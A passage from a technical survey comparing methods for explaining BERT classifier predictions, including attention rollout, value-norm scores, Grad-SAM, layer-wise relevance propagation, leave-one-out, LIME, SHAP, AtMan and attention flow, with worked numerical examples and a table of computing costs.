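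More generally, rollout would be exact in a network where attention passed vectors on unchanged and nothing else altered them, but BERT's value matrices, normalisation and feed-forward networks all alter them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, describes rollout as empirically motivated but lacking theoretical justification. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urged caution because of their simplifying assumptions.

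### Correcting for the size of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what each position adds to a head's output instead of only the weight on it. The vector that position *j* adds to position *i* is αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where xⱼ is the incoming vector at *j* and

f(x) = (xWᵛ + bᵛ)Wᴼ

The part in brackets is the value vector, and Wᴼ is the head's share of the matrix that mixes the heads together. The score is the length, or norm, of the added vector: ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖. It can reverse a ranking by attention weight, as in this invented case:

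[SEP]: weight 0.80 × length 0.5 = 0.40

bad: weight 0.15 × length 4.0 = 0.60

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to pre-trained BERT-base on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The vector lengths varied by 22 percent around their mean in an average head, and in one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads tended to give [SEP] more weight when its vector was shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for other tokens. Measured by norm, [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation contributed little.

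This is better evidence for the "no-op" reading of [SEP] than Clark and colleagues' gradient test, because it measures what the head collects and not just its sensitivity to small changes. It also counts against rollout, which uses the large weights on [SEP] as a measure of how much [SEP] contributes.

Common words had shorter vectors too. When the researchers ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words by shortening their vectors, and attention weights don't reflect this.

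In 2021 the group extended the method to the rest of the attention block. The block's output at position *i* is the normalised sum of its old vector and everything that the heads add:

yᵢ = Norm(xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ))

Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation *s* and multiplies by learned numbers γ. If *s* is kept at the value it had in the actual run, the whole calculation splits exactly into one piece per position (plus a constant). The piece from *j* is

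γ ⊙ (cᵢⱼ − mean(cᵢⱼ)) / s, where cᵢⱼ = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ), plus xᵢ when j = i

and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The length of each piece is the new score, which removes the need to guess a fixed share for the residual connection.

Rollout can also use a matrix of measured contributions within each layer in place of the matrix A. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, ALTI, which measures how much each position contributes to the output of each attention block and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Another version, ALTI-Logit, splits the model's output score into contributions from each token. Arras and colleagues did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT because BERT normalises after each block instead of before it, which would have required a substantial redesign of the algorithm.

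Lengths can also mislead, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, yet both get high scores. More importantly, the 2020 study examined a pre-trained network on Wikipedia text, with no classifier, so its results show what BERT's heads collect but not which words decide a prediction.

### Multiplying attention by gradients

Each score so far is the same for every label. Rollout, for example, gives "bad" a score of 0.345 for both "negative" and "positive", and it cannot show whether a word counts for or against a label. Gradients can make the scores specific to a label.

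*Grad-SAM*, the work of Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score *s* with respect to that weight. It replaces negative gradients with zero and averages over all *L* layers, *M* heads and *N* positions that attend to the token:

rᵢ = (1/LMN) Σₗ Σₘ Σⱼ αⱼᵢ · max(0, ∂s/∂αⱼᵢ)

Multiplying attention weights by gradients gives each label its own explanation. Suppose a head gives "bad" a weight of 0.2 and "film" a weight of 0.6, and the gradients of the "negative" score are 0.5 and −0.1. The products are 0.10 for "bad" and −0.06 for "film", and the negative product is set to 0. If the gradients of the "positive" score have the opposite signs, −0.5 and 0.1, then "bad" gets 0 and "film" gets 0.06.

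The gradients also deal with a problem in the standard recipe. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can affect the prediction, so the gradients for all the other rows are zero and those rows add nothing to the sum. But Grad-SAM does not trace how information from different words mixes across layers. A layer 10 weight on the position of "film" counts towards "film", even if the vector there mostly holds information about "bad".

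Barkan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks and masked the fifth of the tokens with the highest scores. These are the resulting drops in accuracy, where a larger drop suggests a better explanation:

| Score | Review sentences (SST) | News topics (AG News) | Full reviews (IMDB) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from [CLS] | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
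| All attention, averaged | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| Attention × gradients, negatives kept | 0.152 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.103 |
| Positive gradients alone | 0.179 | 0.132 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.195 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.122 |

Grad-SAM did best on three of the four tasks. On news topics, [CLS] attention did better, with 0.177 against 0.140. In a second test, which kept only the top-scoring tokens and masked the rest, Grad-SAM was slightly ahead on news as well. The classifier's F1 score was 0.921 with the tokens Grad-SAM chose and 0.911 with those [CLS] attention chose, compared with 0.942 on the full text.

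In the table's rows for partial versions, positive gradients alone came close to Grad-SAM on every task, while attention weights alone did much worse. Most of the method's success comes from the gradients, and the weights add a modest improvement. Removing the negative gradients matters more than adding the weights. Barkan and colleagues found that many weights close to zero had negative gradients, and together these outweighed the few large weights with positive gradients.

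Chefer and colleagues combine gradients with tracing through the layers. Their method also needs each weight's relevance, which is its share of the label's score according to a calculation that runs backwards through the network. For each layer *l* they compute

Āₗ = I + meanₕ((∇Aₗʰ ⊙ Rₗʰ)⁺)

where ∇Aₗʰ holds the gradients for head *h*, Rₗʰ holds the relevances, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. They then multiply the matrices together as in rollout, C = Ā_L · … · Ā₁, and read the [CLS] row.

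They tested the method on BERT-base with a test set of 200 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that justified the label. It matched the marked passages better than rollout, last-layer attention and the other baselines did, for every number of selected tokens from 10 to 80. This agreement with human choices is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

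Their more detailed tests were on images, where a Transformer treats small patches of a picture like words. When they used the scores to separate objects from the background, the full method classified 79.7 percent of pixels correctly and rollout 73.5 percent. Using only the last layer, without multiplying through the layers, still gave 78.3 percent, so most of the gain came from adding information about the output, as with Grad-SAM.

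A later version by the same group drops the relevances and multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before rollout. Researchers still use both kinds of rollout. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), a study of bird photographs, uses plain rollout to see where a model attends in general and gradient-weighted rollout to see which regions support a particular class.

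Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, compared explanation methods on BERT classifiers for film reviews and news. Methods that alter the input (SHAP and direct Shapley values) did best overall, followed by gradient-weighted attention, while methods using attention alone were notably weaker. One gradient-weighted score performed about as well as SHAP, allowing for uncertainty. They derive this score from Shapley values, but it is in effect the [CLS] row of the Grad-SAM products, averaged over heads and layers. The tests measured how the output changed when tokens were masked. SHAP computes its scores in the same way, so the tests may have favoured it.

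### Propagating relevance through the whole network

The relevances in Chefer and colleagues' formula come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that starts from the label's score and divides it among the network's components, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. In a linear step, each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

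If one input contributes 4 and another contributes 2 to an output of 6, and that output has a relevance of 3, the inputs get relevances of 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the part assigned to constants in the network.

Attention doesn't fit this rule, because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and passes all the relevance to the value vectors. A word then gets credit for the information a head took from it, but not for causing the head to attend to another word.

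Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give credit for both. Their method splits the relevance of every product equally between its two factors. For an attention weight, this gives

R(αᵢⱼ) = Σₚ αᵢⱼ vⱼₚ Rᵢₚ / (2oᵢₚ)

where *p* runs over the entries of the value vector *v* and the head's output *o*. The relevance of the weights then passes back through softmax to the comparisons *z* between queries and keys:

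R(zᵢⱼ) = zᵢⱼ (R(αᵢⱼ) − αᵢⱼ Σₖ R(αᵢₖ))

From there it continues to the queries and keys themselves. Normalisation passes relevance on unchanged.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on larger and newer models than BERT. On film reviews with LLaMa 2, a text-generating model, they masked tokens from most to least relevant and then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and gradient-weighted rollout 1.61. Plain rollout scored −0.64, worse than random scores (−0.01). The test is partly unfair to rollout because LLaMa 2 processes text in one direction only, and Abnar and Zuidema had warned that in such models rollout is biased towards early tokens unless the user corrects for it.

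On BERT itself, the findings conflict. You and colleagues compared the methods with leave-one-out on BERT-base, and also ran a masking test similar to the one by Achtibat and colleagues:

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Masking test, SST | Masking test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
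| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on single sentences, but the difference almost disappeared on full reviews. In the masking test, AttnLRP scored slightly higher on sentences and CP-LRP scored higher on reviews. Leave-one-out scored less than half as much as either method on full reviews, so it is a doubtful standard for long texts. A long review often expresses the same opinion several times, so removing any one word may change the prediction little.

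You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's disagreement with leave-one-out to the softmax rule, especially in the middle and late layers. When the scores going into the softmax are large but similar, the attention weights are nearly equal, and a rule based on small changes misses the large effect of removing a word completely.

Arras and colleagues got the opposite ranking with a different task. They had BERT choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb and checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. In BERT-base, AttnLRP ranked the subject in the top two for 77.5 percent of sentences, compared with 68.8 percent for LRP with the attention weights held fixed and 8.0 percent for random scores. The size of the input gradient, a much simpler measure, also reached 77.5 percent. In the larger BERT, AttnLRP reached 64.1 percent and the gradient 55.5 percent. The test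 assumes that BERT relies on the subject, which is likely but not certain for any given sentence.

One objection to AttnLRP's equal split is that relevances depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Both networks give the same output for every input, so their explanations should not differ. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input in both cases. You et al. confirmed the problem in a small image classifier with a simplified form of attention, where AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent versions had a correlation of only 0.79. BERT applies softmax between its two multiplications, so nobody can reorder them in the same way, and the size of the problem in BERT is unknown.

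*Revisiting LRP* also points out that earlier LRP methods for Transformers ignore the encoding of word positions and so lose part of the relevance. In BERT, each input vector includes a position vector, so a score for the word "bad" could combine the effects of the word and its place in the sentence.

### Where a method stops being a reading of attention

Rollout and flow use only the trained model's attention weights. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps plain rollout, even though it is not class-specific, because using only the weights stays closest to how the model routes information. Methods based on value norms also use the vectors that the weights multiply, but they still describe what attention moves during a forward pass.

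Methods that use gradients can reasonably be classed separately from those that use attention weights alone. Gradients depend on everything between a weight and the output, including the feed-forward networks and the classifier, and computing them takes a backward pass. A Grad-SAM score can be high even when the attention weight is small, if the output is very sensitive to that weight. In Chefer and colleagues' formula, the attention weights no longer appear on their own, only their gradients and relevances. AttnLRP goes further by explaining the whole network and treating attention as one of several kinds of operation.

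If Grad-SAM or AttnLRP finds the right words in a BERT classifier, that is evidence for gradients or relevance propagation, but a heatmap of raw attention from the same classifier may still be wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score each part of an input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap. For the methods here, these would include the share given to the residual connection, the treatment of negative gradients and the rule for dividing relevance.

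## Explaining a prediction by changing the input

Researchers usually check whether attention scores pick out the right words by masking a word and recording how the output changes. Perturbation-based explanation uses that change as the explanation. It needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works the same way on BERT as on a model without attention.

Take a BERT classifier that reads the review "good plot, great cast". The user hides words with [MASK], the token that stood in for hidden words during BERT's pre-training, and gets these (invented) results:

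| Input | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| good plot, great cast | 0.95 |
| good plot, [MASK] cast | 0.90 |
| [MASK] plot, great cast | 0.90 |
| [MASK] plot, [MASK] cast | 0.50 |

Either word alone is enough for the classifier to make this prediction, and adding the other has little effect. The methods below use these same four numbers but compute quite different scores for the two words.

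### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new output from the original. Here each word scores 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. If BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the user should mask all the pieces together, because a remaining piece can reveal the word.

The scores depend on which output the user measures. Removing "great" from the review lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, which is a ninth of the full review's distance from 0.50. The same removal lowers the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), from 2.94 to 2.20, which is a quarter of the full review's distance from 0.

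*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) describes an early version for text. It scores a word by the relative change in −log P when the word is removed, where P is the probability of the correct label. In the example, removing "great" raises −log P from 0.051 to 0.105, a score of 1.05. Dividing by the original value produces very large scores when the classifier was already confident. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in one of the paper's models, a recurrent network from before BERT.

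A negative score means the classifier does better without the word, so negative scores can help users find errors. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Li and colleagues found similar cases where a sentiment word described the plot or the sentence was ironic. To explain a classifier's prediction rather than find its errors, the user should measure the predicted label instead of the correct one.

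The user also has to choose what replaces the missing word:

- Deleting it leaves "plot, great cast", which reads naturally. But every later word moves forward and gets a different position vector, so the change in output mixes two effects.
- [MASK] keeps the positions fixed. However, the reviews used in fine-tuning don't contain [MASK], so the classifier never learned how to treat it.
- A word sampled from other reviews is at least a real word, but it may not fit ("yesterday plot") and may carry a sentiment of its own. Averaging over many samples reduces the second problem.

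### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes several words at a time and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the text, keeping a random selection of words in each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
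4. Select the *K* most useful words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using those words and the weights from step 3. Each word's coefficient is its score.

The last step minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², where *f* is the classifier's output for copy *z*, *g* is the linear model's estimate and π is the copy's weight. The user must set *N*, *K*, σ, the distance measure and the replacement for missing words. Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance for text and treat a text as a set of words without order, so removing a word that occurs twice removes both occurrences. This suits BERT poorly, because BERT can treat the two occurrences differently.

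Suppose LIME draws each of the four versions in the example equally often and gives a weight of 1 to the full review, 0.5 to each version with one word missing and 0.1 to the version with both missing. The fitted score is then 0.12 for each word. If σ is so small that the version with both missing has no influence, the score falls to 0.05, the same as leave-one-out. If σ is so large that all versions count equally, it rises to 0.225. Changing σ alone therefore changes the scores more than fourfold.

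A straight line also fits these data badly. At the middle setting, it predicts 0.97 for the full review, where the classifier gave 0.95, and 0.73 for the version with both words missing, where the classifier gave 0.50. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user with the explanation, which would warn of a poor fit like this one.

LIME can still reveal gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The explanation pointed to a fault in the data that could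 not be seen from the accuracy figure, and the researchers could confirm it by counting words.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a text, the players are the words and the payoff is the classifier's output. A word's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins the words already present, over all the orders in which the words could arrive:

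φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *M* is the number of words, *S* runs over every group of words that leaves out word *i*, and v(S) is the output when only the words in *S* are present.

The example has two orders, if "plot" and "cast" stay in place throughout:

| Order | Added by "good" | Added by "great" |
|---|---|---|
| good, then great | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |
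| great, then good | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| **Average** | **0.225** | **0.225** |

The values add up to 0.45, the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.50. The two leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.10.

Both sets of numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures how much less positive the output would be if one word were removed and the rest stayed, so 0.05 is the number to use for someone who wants to know whether deleting "great" would change the decision. The Shapley value divides the rise from 0.50 to 0.95 between the words, taking into account that they can substitute for each other. The resulting 0.225 is more useful to someone who wants to know what made the review positive, since leave-one-out makes both words look almost irrelevant.

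The two methods can disagree about whether a word raises or lowers the predicted probability. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.10 for "not good", 0.90 for "good" alone, 0.30 for "not" alone and 0.50 for neither. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, because adding "good" after "not" makes the phrase more negative. Its Shapley value is +0.10, the average of −0.20 and the +0.40 it adds when "not" is absent. Averaging these opposite effects hides the fact that the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present.

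Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought Shapley values and LIME together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They consider explanations that give each word a score and add the scores to a base value, the output expected when no words are known. They prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the base value and the scores must add up to the model's output. Second, a missing word must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee the first condition, which is why LIME could give 0.97 instead of 0.95 in the earlier example.

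A review of 20 words has more than a million possible versions, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. KernelSHAP does this with LIME's regression, but replaces the distance-based weight with

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)]

where *k* is the number of words kept and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. In a 10-word review, a copy with nine words left has a weight of 0.1, and so does a copy with only one word left. A copy with five words left has about 0.0014. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to copies from which almost everything has gone. The formula is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the fit to match both exactly. The user no longer has to choose σ, but still chooses the number of copies and the replacement for missing words.

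SHAP's library also has a partition method, which needs fewer versions of the text because it groups the words first. It builds a tree that joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and phrases into longer passages. At the top of the tree, it treats the two halves of the review as two players and divides the credit between them as in the table above. It then splits each half in two and repeats the calculation, with the other half either entirely present or entirely absent. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped players. For two words, they are the same as ordinary Shapley values. For longer texts, they depend on the tree, because the method never tests a word alongside only part of a distant phrase, so the grouping is another setting to report.

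### Are the altered texts too strange?

Masking "good" and "great" in a review can produce text such as "[MASK] plot, [MASK] cast", which nobody would write. The classifier's output may then reflect its response to unfamiliar text rather than the absence of those words. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) raise this objection to methods that replace a token with a fixed value such as zero. They argue that the explanations are misleading because the resulting sentences lie outside the range of the training data.

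The problem grows with the number of missing words. Suppose the classifier tends to label strange texts as positive and gives 0.70 instead of 0.50 when both words are masked. Each Shapley value then falls from 0.225 to 0.125, while the leave-one-out scores stay at 0.05 because leave-one-out never uses the text with both words masked. KernelSHAP is especially vulnerable to this problem because it gives some of its highest weights to copies with almost no words left.

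BERT is better suited to input with hidden tokens than many models, because its pre-training included [MASK]. But at most 15 percent of the tokens in the pre-training texts were hidden, and fine-tuning can change how the network responds to [MASK]. A developer could train the classifier to handle such input by including reviews with hidden tokens in the fine-tuning data. The explanation would then describe the newly trained classifier and might not hold for one already in use.

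Kim and colleagues propose "marginalising out" each token instead, which means averaging the output over the words that could fill the gap:

f(text without word i) = Σ_w p(w | the other words) · f(text with w in place of word i)

A language model can supply the probabilities *p*, and BERT's own pre-training makes it suitable for this. Suppose the model fills the gap in "the cast was ___" with "good" 50 percent of the time, "great" 30 percent and "bad" 20 percent. A person might write any of these three sentences. If the classifier outputs 0.94, 0.95 and 0.10 for them, the weighted average is 0.775, and "great" scores 0.95 − 0.775 = 0.175.

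When a language model chooses the replacements, however, the score compares "great" with its likely substitutes, so it depends on the language model as well as the classifier. If the context makes a word almost certain, the language model puts the same word back and the score is close to zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on that word.

The choice is harder for Shapley values, which need an output for every combination of missing words. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define that output. The user can put a fixed reference such as [MASK] in each gap, average over replacements chosen independently of the remaining words, or average over replacements that fit those words. The third method keeps the texts realistic but is hard to estimate. It agrees with the second only when the features are independent of one another, and words in a sentence are not. It can also credit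 a word that the classifier ignores, if that word helps to predict another word that the classifier uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the third way, but their practical approximations assume independence.

Another reply is to accept that the masked texts are strange and interpret the scores more narrowly. If an auditor asks what the classifier would output with a word blacked out, masking gives the exact answer. The objection applies when someone treats the output for a mostly masked review as the output for "no information", as SHAP's base value requires.

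### AtMan: weakening a word's attention

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) changes the model's attention scores and leaves the text as it is. It reduces the attention to one token at a time and measures how the output changes, so it is a form of leave-one-out.

AtMan changes the attention scores just before softmax, when each head has a score for every pair of positions. It multiplies the scores for attention *to* the chosen token by 1 − f, in every head and layer. The researchers chose f = 0.9 after trying a range of values. The token's explanation score is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, where cross-entropy is −log of the target word's probability. In their example, a text-generating model completes "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with "fries". The original cross-entropy is 1.72, and "burgers" gets the highest explanation score, 14.2.

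In the invented head from the one-word review "dull", the scores before softmax were 1 for [CLS], 2 for "dull" and 0 for [SEP], which gave "dull" a weight of 0.67. Multiplying the score for "dull" by 0.1 reduces it to 0.2 and lowers the weight to 0.25. But if the score had been −2, the same step would have changed it to −0.2 and raised the weight from 0.04 to 0.18. Scores before softmax can be negative, so the method sometimes strengthens the attention it is meant to reduce.

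AtMan also tries to handle words that can stand in for each other, which is why "good" and "great" got only 0.05 each. It compares the tokens' input vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. When it suppresses a token, it also suppresses every token with a similarity *s* of at least 0.7 to it, multiplying the scores by 1 − f·s. If "good" and "great" had a similarity of 0.8, suppressing "good" would also multiply the scores for "great" by 0.28. The measured change would be closer to the joint effect of the two words, but it would no longer show the effect of each word separately.

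Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on GPT-J, a text-generating model, using passages in which people had marked the answers to questions. AtMan had a mean average precision of 73.7, compared with 72.7 for Chefer and colleagues' method and about 50 for two simpler gradient methods. Chefer and colleagues' method did slightly better on average recall. The test measures agreement with the marked answers, but GPT-J may also have used other parts of the passage. The other tests used image-and-text models. None of the tests used a BERT classifier, although nothing in the procedure rules one out.

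The AtMan researchers argue that their method avoids the shift in input that masking causes, because it does not alter the value vectors directly. This answers only part of the unnatural-input objection, since the text is normal but the network would not have produced the attention pattern. Eggen and colleagues note that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so changing the weights alone creates a state that doesn't match any trained model. AtMan may lessen this problem by suppressing attention only partly, since the AtMan researchers got unsatisfactory results when they masked tokens completely.

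### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Shapley values can also be defined for games that don't involve changing the text. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) set out to prove that attention flow, a score computed by treating attention weights as pipe capacities, is a Shapley value of this kind. The players are tokens in the same layer, and the payoff for a group of tokens is the flow through the network when only those tokens may carry it.

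Their proof computes the maximum flow once, for the whole network. Blocking a token then removes exactly the flow that passed through it, and they argue that the flow through the other tokens doesn't change. A token therefore adds the same amount to every group it joins, so its average contribution over all orders is that amount.

This game is very different from the one SHAP uses. In the film review, SHAP divides up a change in the probability of "positive", while this game divides up a quantity of attention that is the same for every label. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the result holds only for total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. The properties of Shapley values guarantee that the flow is divided fairly, but not that it has anything to do with the prediction.

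The proof also has a gap. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) notes that tokens can compete for capacity further along. Suppose that two tokens can each send 0.5 to the same position, but that position can pass on only 0.5. Each token adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value should be 0.25. A single run of the algorithm may instead assign all 0.5 to one token and none to the other. Those scores can't be Shapley values, which are always equal for tokens with identical roles.

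Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token in the example then gets 0.5. Their method matches the attention flow procedure in the previous section, but they call its link to Shapley values trivial. Any numbers are the Shapley values of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

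That fact also limits another of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's results, that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values for any game unless all tokens receive equal attention. Their argument defines the payoff as the total attention that a group of tokens gives. Every token gives exactly 1, so all tokens would have to get the same value. If the payoff were instead the total attention that the group receives, raw attention weights would also be Shapley values. Their result for leave-one-out is more informative because it compares the two methods on the same payoff, as with the 0.05 and the 0.225.

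Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, keep the single run and remove the ambiguity. They show that a network often has many maximum flows, so the 2021 scores are not well defined. Their method adds a penalty that grows without limit as the flow through any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity:

−μ Σₑ [log(fₑ − lₑ) + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

where fₑ is the flow through pipe *e*, lₑ and uₑ are its lower and upper limits and μ is a small positive number. The penalty leaves only one best solution. In the example with two competing tokens, it would split the flow evenly, giving each close to 0.25. The researchers prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but again for a payoff that adds up the tokens' own flows.

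They also masked the top-scoring tokens in several Transformer classifiers and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, where a larger fall is better:

| Method | Review sentences (SST-2) | Full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.382 | 0.367 |
| Flow, attention weights as capacities | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Flow, attention × positive gradients as capacities | 0.427 | 0.498 |

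With plain attention weights, flow beat LIME on single sentences but did worse than both perturbation methods on full reviews. Adding gradients produced the good results, as it did for Grad-SAM. The Shapley property contributed little, since the versions of flow with and without gradients both have it.

### Building attention into a Shapley game

In August 2025, Eggen and colleagues proposed three games whose payoffs come from Grad-SAM's products of attention weights and positive gradients. Unlike total flow, these payoffs are specific to a label. The method gets the weights and gradients from one forward and one backward pass through the model, without changing the text.

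In the first game, the payoff is the sum of the products from [CLS] to the words in the group. Each word's Shapley value is therefore its own product, which is the [CLS]-row score described in the previous section. The second game adds up the products between the words in the group, in both directions. If "good" and "great" attend to each other in a way that supports the label, each gets half the credit for the pair. The third game counts only the larger of the two products for each pair.

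Their comparison on BERT classifiers also included exact Shapley values. For these, they replaced absent words with [MASK] and used only sentences of up to 15 tokens. The measure here is comprehensiveness, the average fall in the predicted label's probability after masking the highest-scoring words:

| Method | Short review sentences |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.074 |
| [CLS] game, attention only | 0.132 |
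| [CLS] game, with gradients | 0.209 |
| Pair game, with gradients | 0.176 |
| Larger-direction game, with gradients | 0.172 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.215 |
| SHAP | 0.216 |

Each of the last five scores has an uncertainty of about 0.02, so the [CLS] game with gradients, which needs no game theory to compute, did about as well as SHAP and exact Shapley values. The two more elaborate games, based on pairs of words, scored lower. The weaker one scored 0.044 below SHAP, about twice the uncertainty. On full reviews, the [CLS] game with gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.236 against 0.178 for SHAP, but SHAP did better on the reverse test, which keeps the top words and masks the rest.

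Eggen and colleagues also compared attention with Shapley interaction values, which measure how much two words contribute jointly beyond their separate effects. If attention between two words showed that BERT was combining them for its prediction, the attention weights should rise and fall with these values. In a preliminary check on selected sentences, the correlations with raw attention were weak and inconsistent. Correlations with the gradients with respect to the attention weights were stronger and appeared in more heads and layers.

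## What each method costs to run

Reading attention weights from BERT takes one forward pass, which the classifier has to make anyway to reach its prediction, plus the memory to store the weights. Methods that alter the input need between about a hundred and several thousand forward passes to explain the same text. Only some forms of attention analysis are slow, such as computing attention flow on long texts or having a person inspect the heads one by one.

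The table shows the computing resources needed to explain BERT-base's prediction for one text. Every token except [CLS] and [SEP] counts as a word, so the two texts have 126 and 510 words. The rows for LIME, KernelSHAP and SHAP's partition method use their software's default settings. The memory column covers only attention weights and their gradients.

| Method | Forward passes, 128 tokens | Forward passes, 512 tokens | Backward passes | Memory, 128 / 512 tokens | Human work |
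|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.4 / 151 MB | Choose layers, heads and row, or inspect 144 heads |
| Rollout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.4 / 151 MB | Set the share of the residual connection |
| Flow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9.4 / 151 MB | The same, plus a long wait on long texts |
| Grad-SAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18.9 / 302 MB | Very little |
| Leave-one-out | 127 | 511 | 0 | None | Choose a replacement for missing words |
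| AtMan | 127 | 511 | 0 | None | Set the strength of suppression |
| SHAP, partition method | 500 | 500 | 0 | None | Choose a replacement and a grouping |
| KernelSHAP | 2,300 | 3,068 | 0 | None | Choose a replacement |
| LIME | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | None | Choose a replacement and σ |
| Exact Shapley values | 8.5 × 10³⁷ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵³ | 0 | None | Choose a replacement |

### One forward pass: attention, rollout and flow

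For a 512-token text, BERT-base produces 144 matrices of 512 × 512 attention weights. At four bytes per weight, they take up 151 MB, about a third of the space BERT-base's parameters need. Storage grows with the square of the text's length, so a 128-token text needs a sixteenth as much. Memory becomes a problem mainly when the user processes many texts at once, since 32 texts of 512 tokens produce 4.8 GB of weights. Someone who wants only the [CLS] row of the last layer can discard the rest and keep about 25 KB per text.

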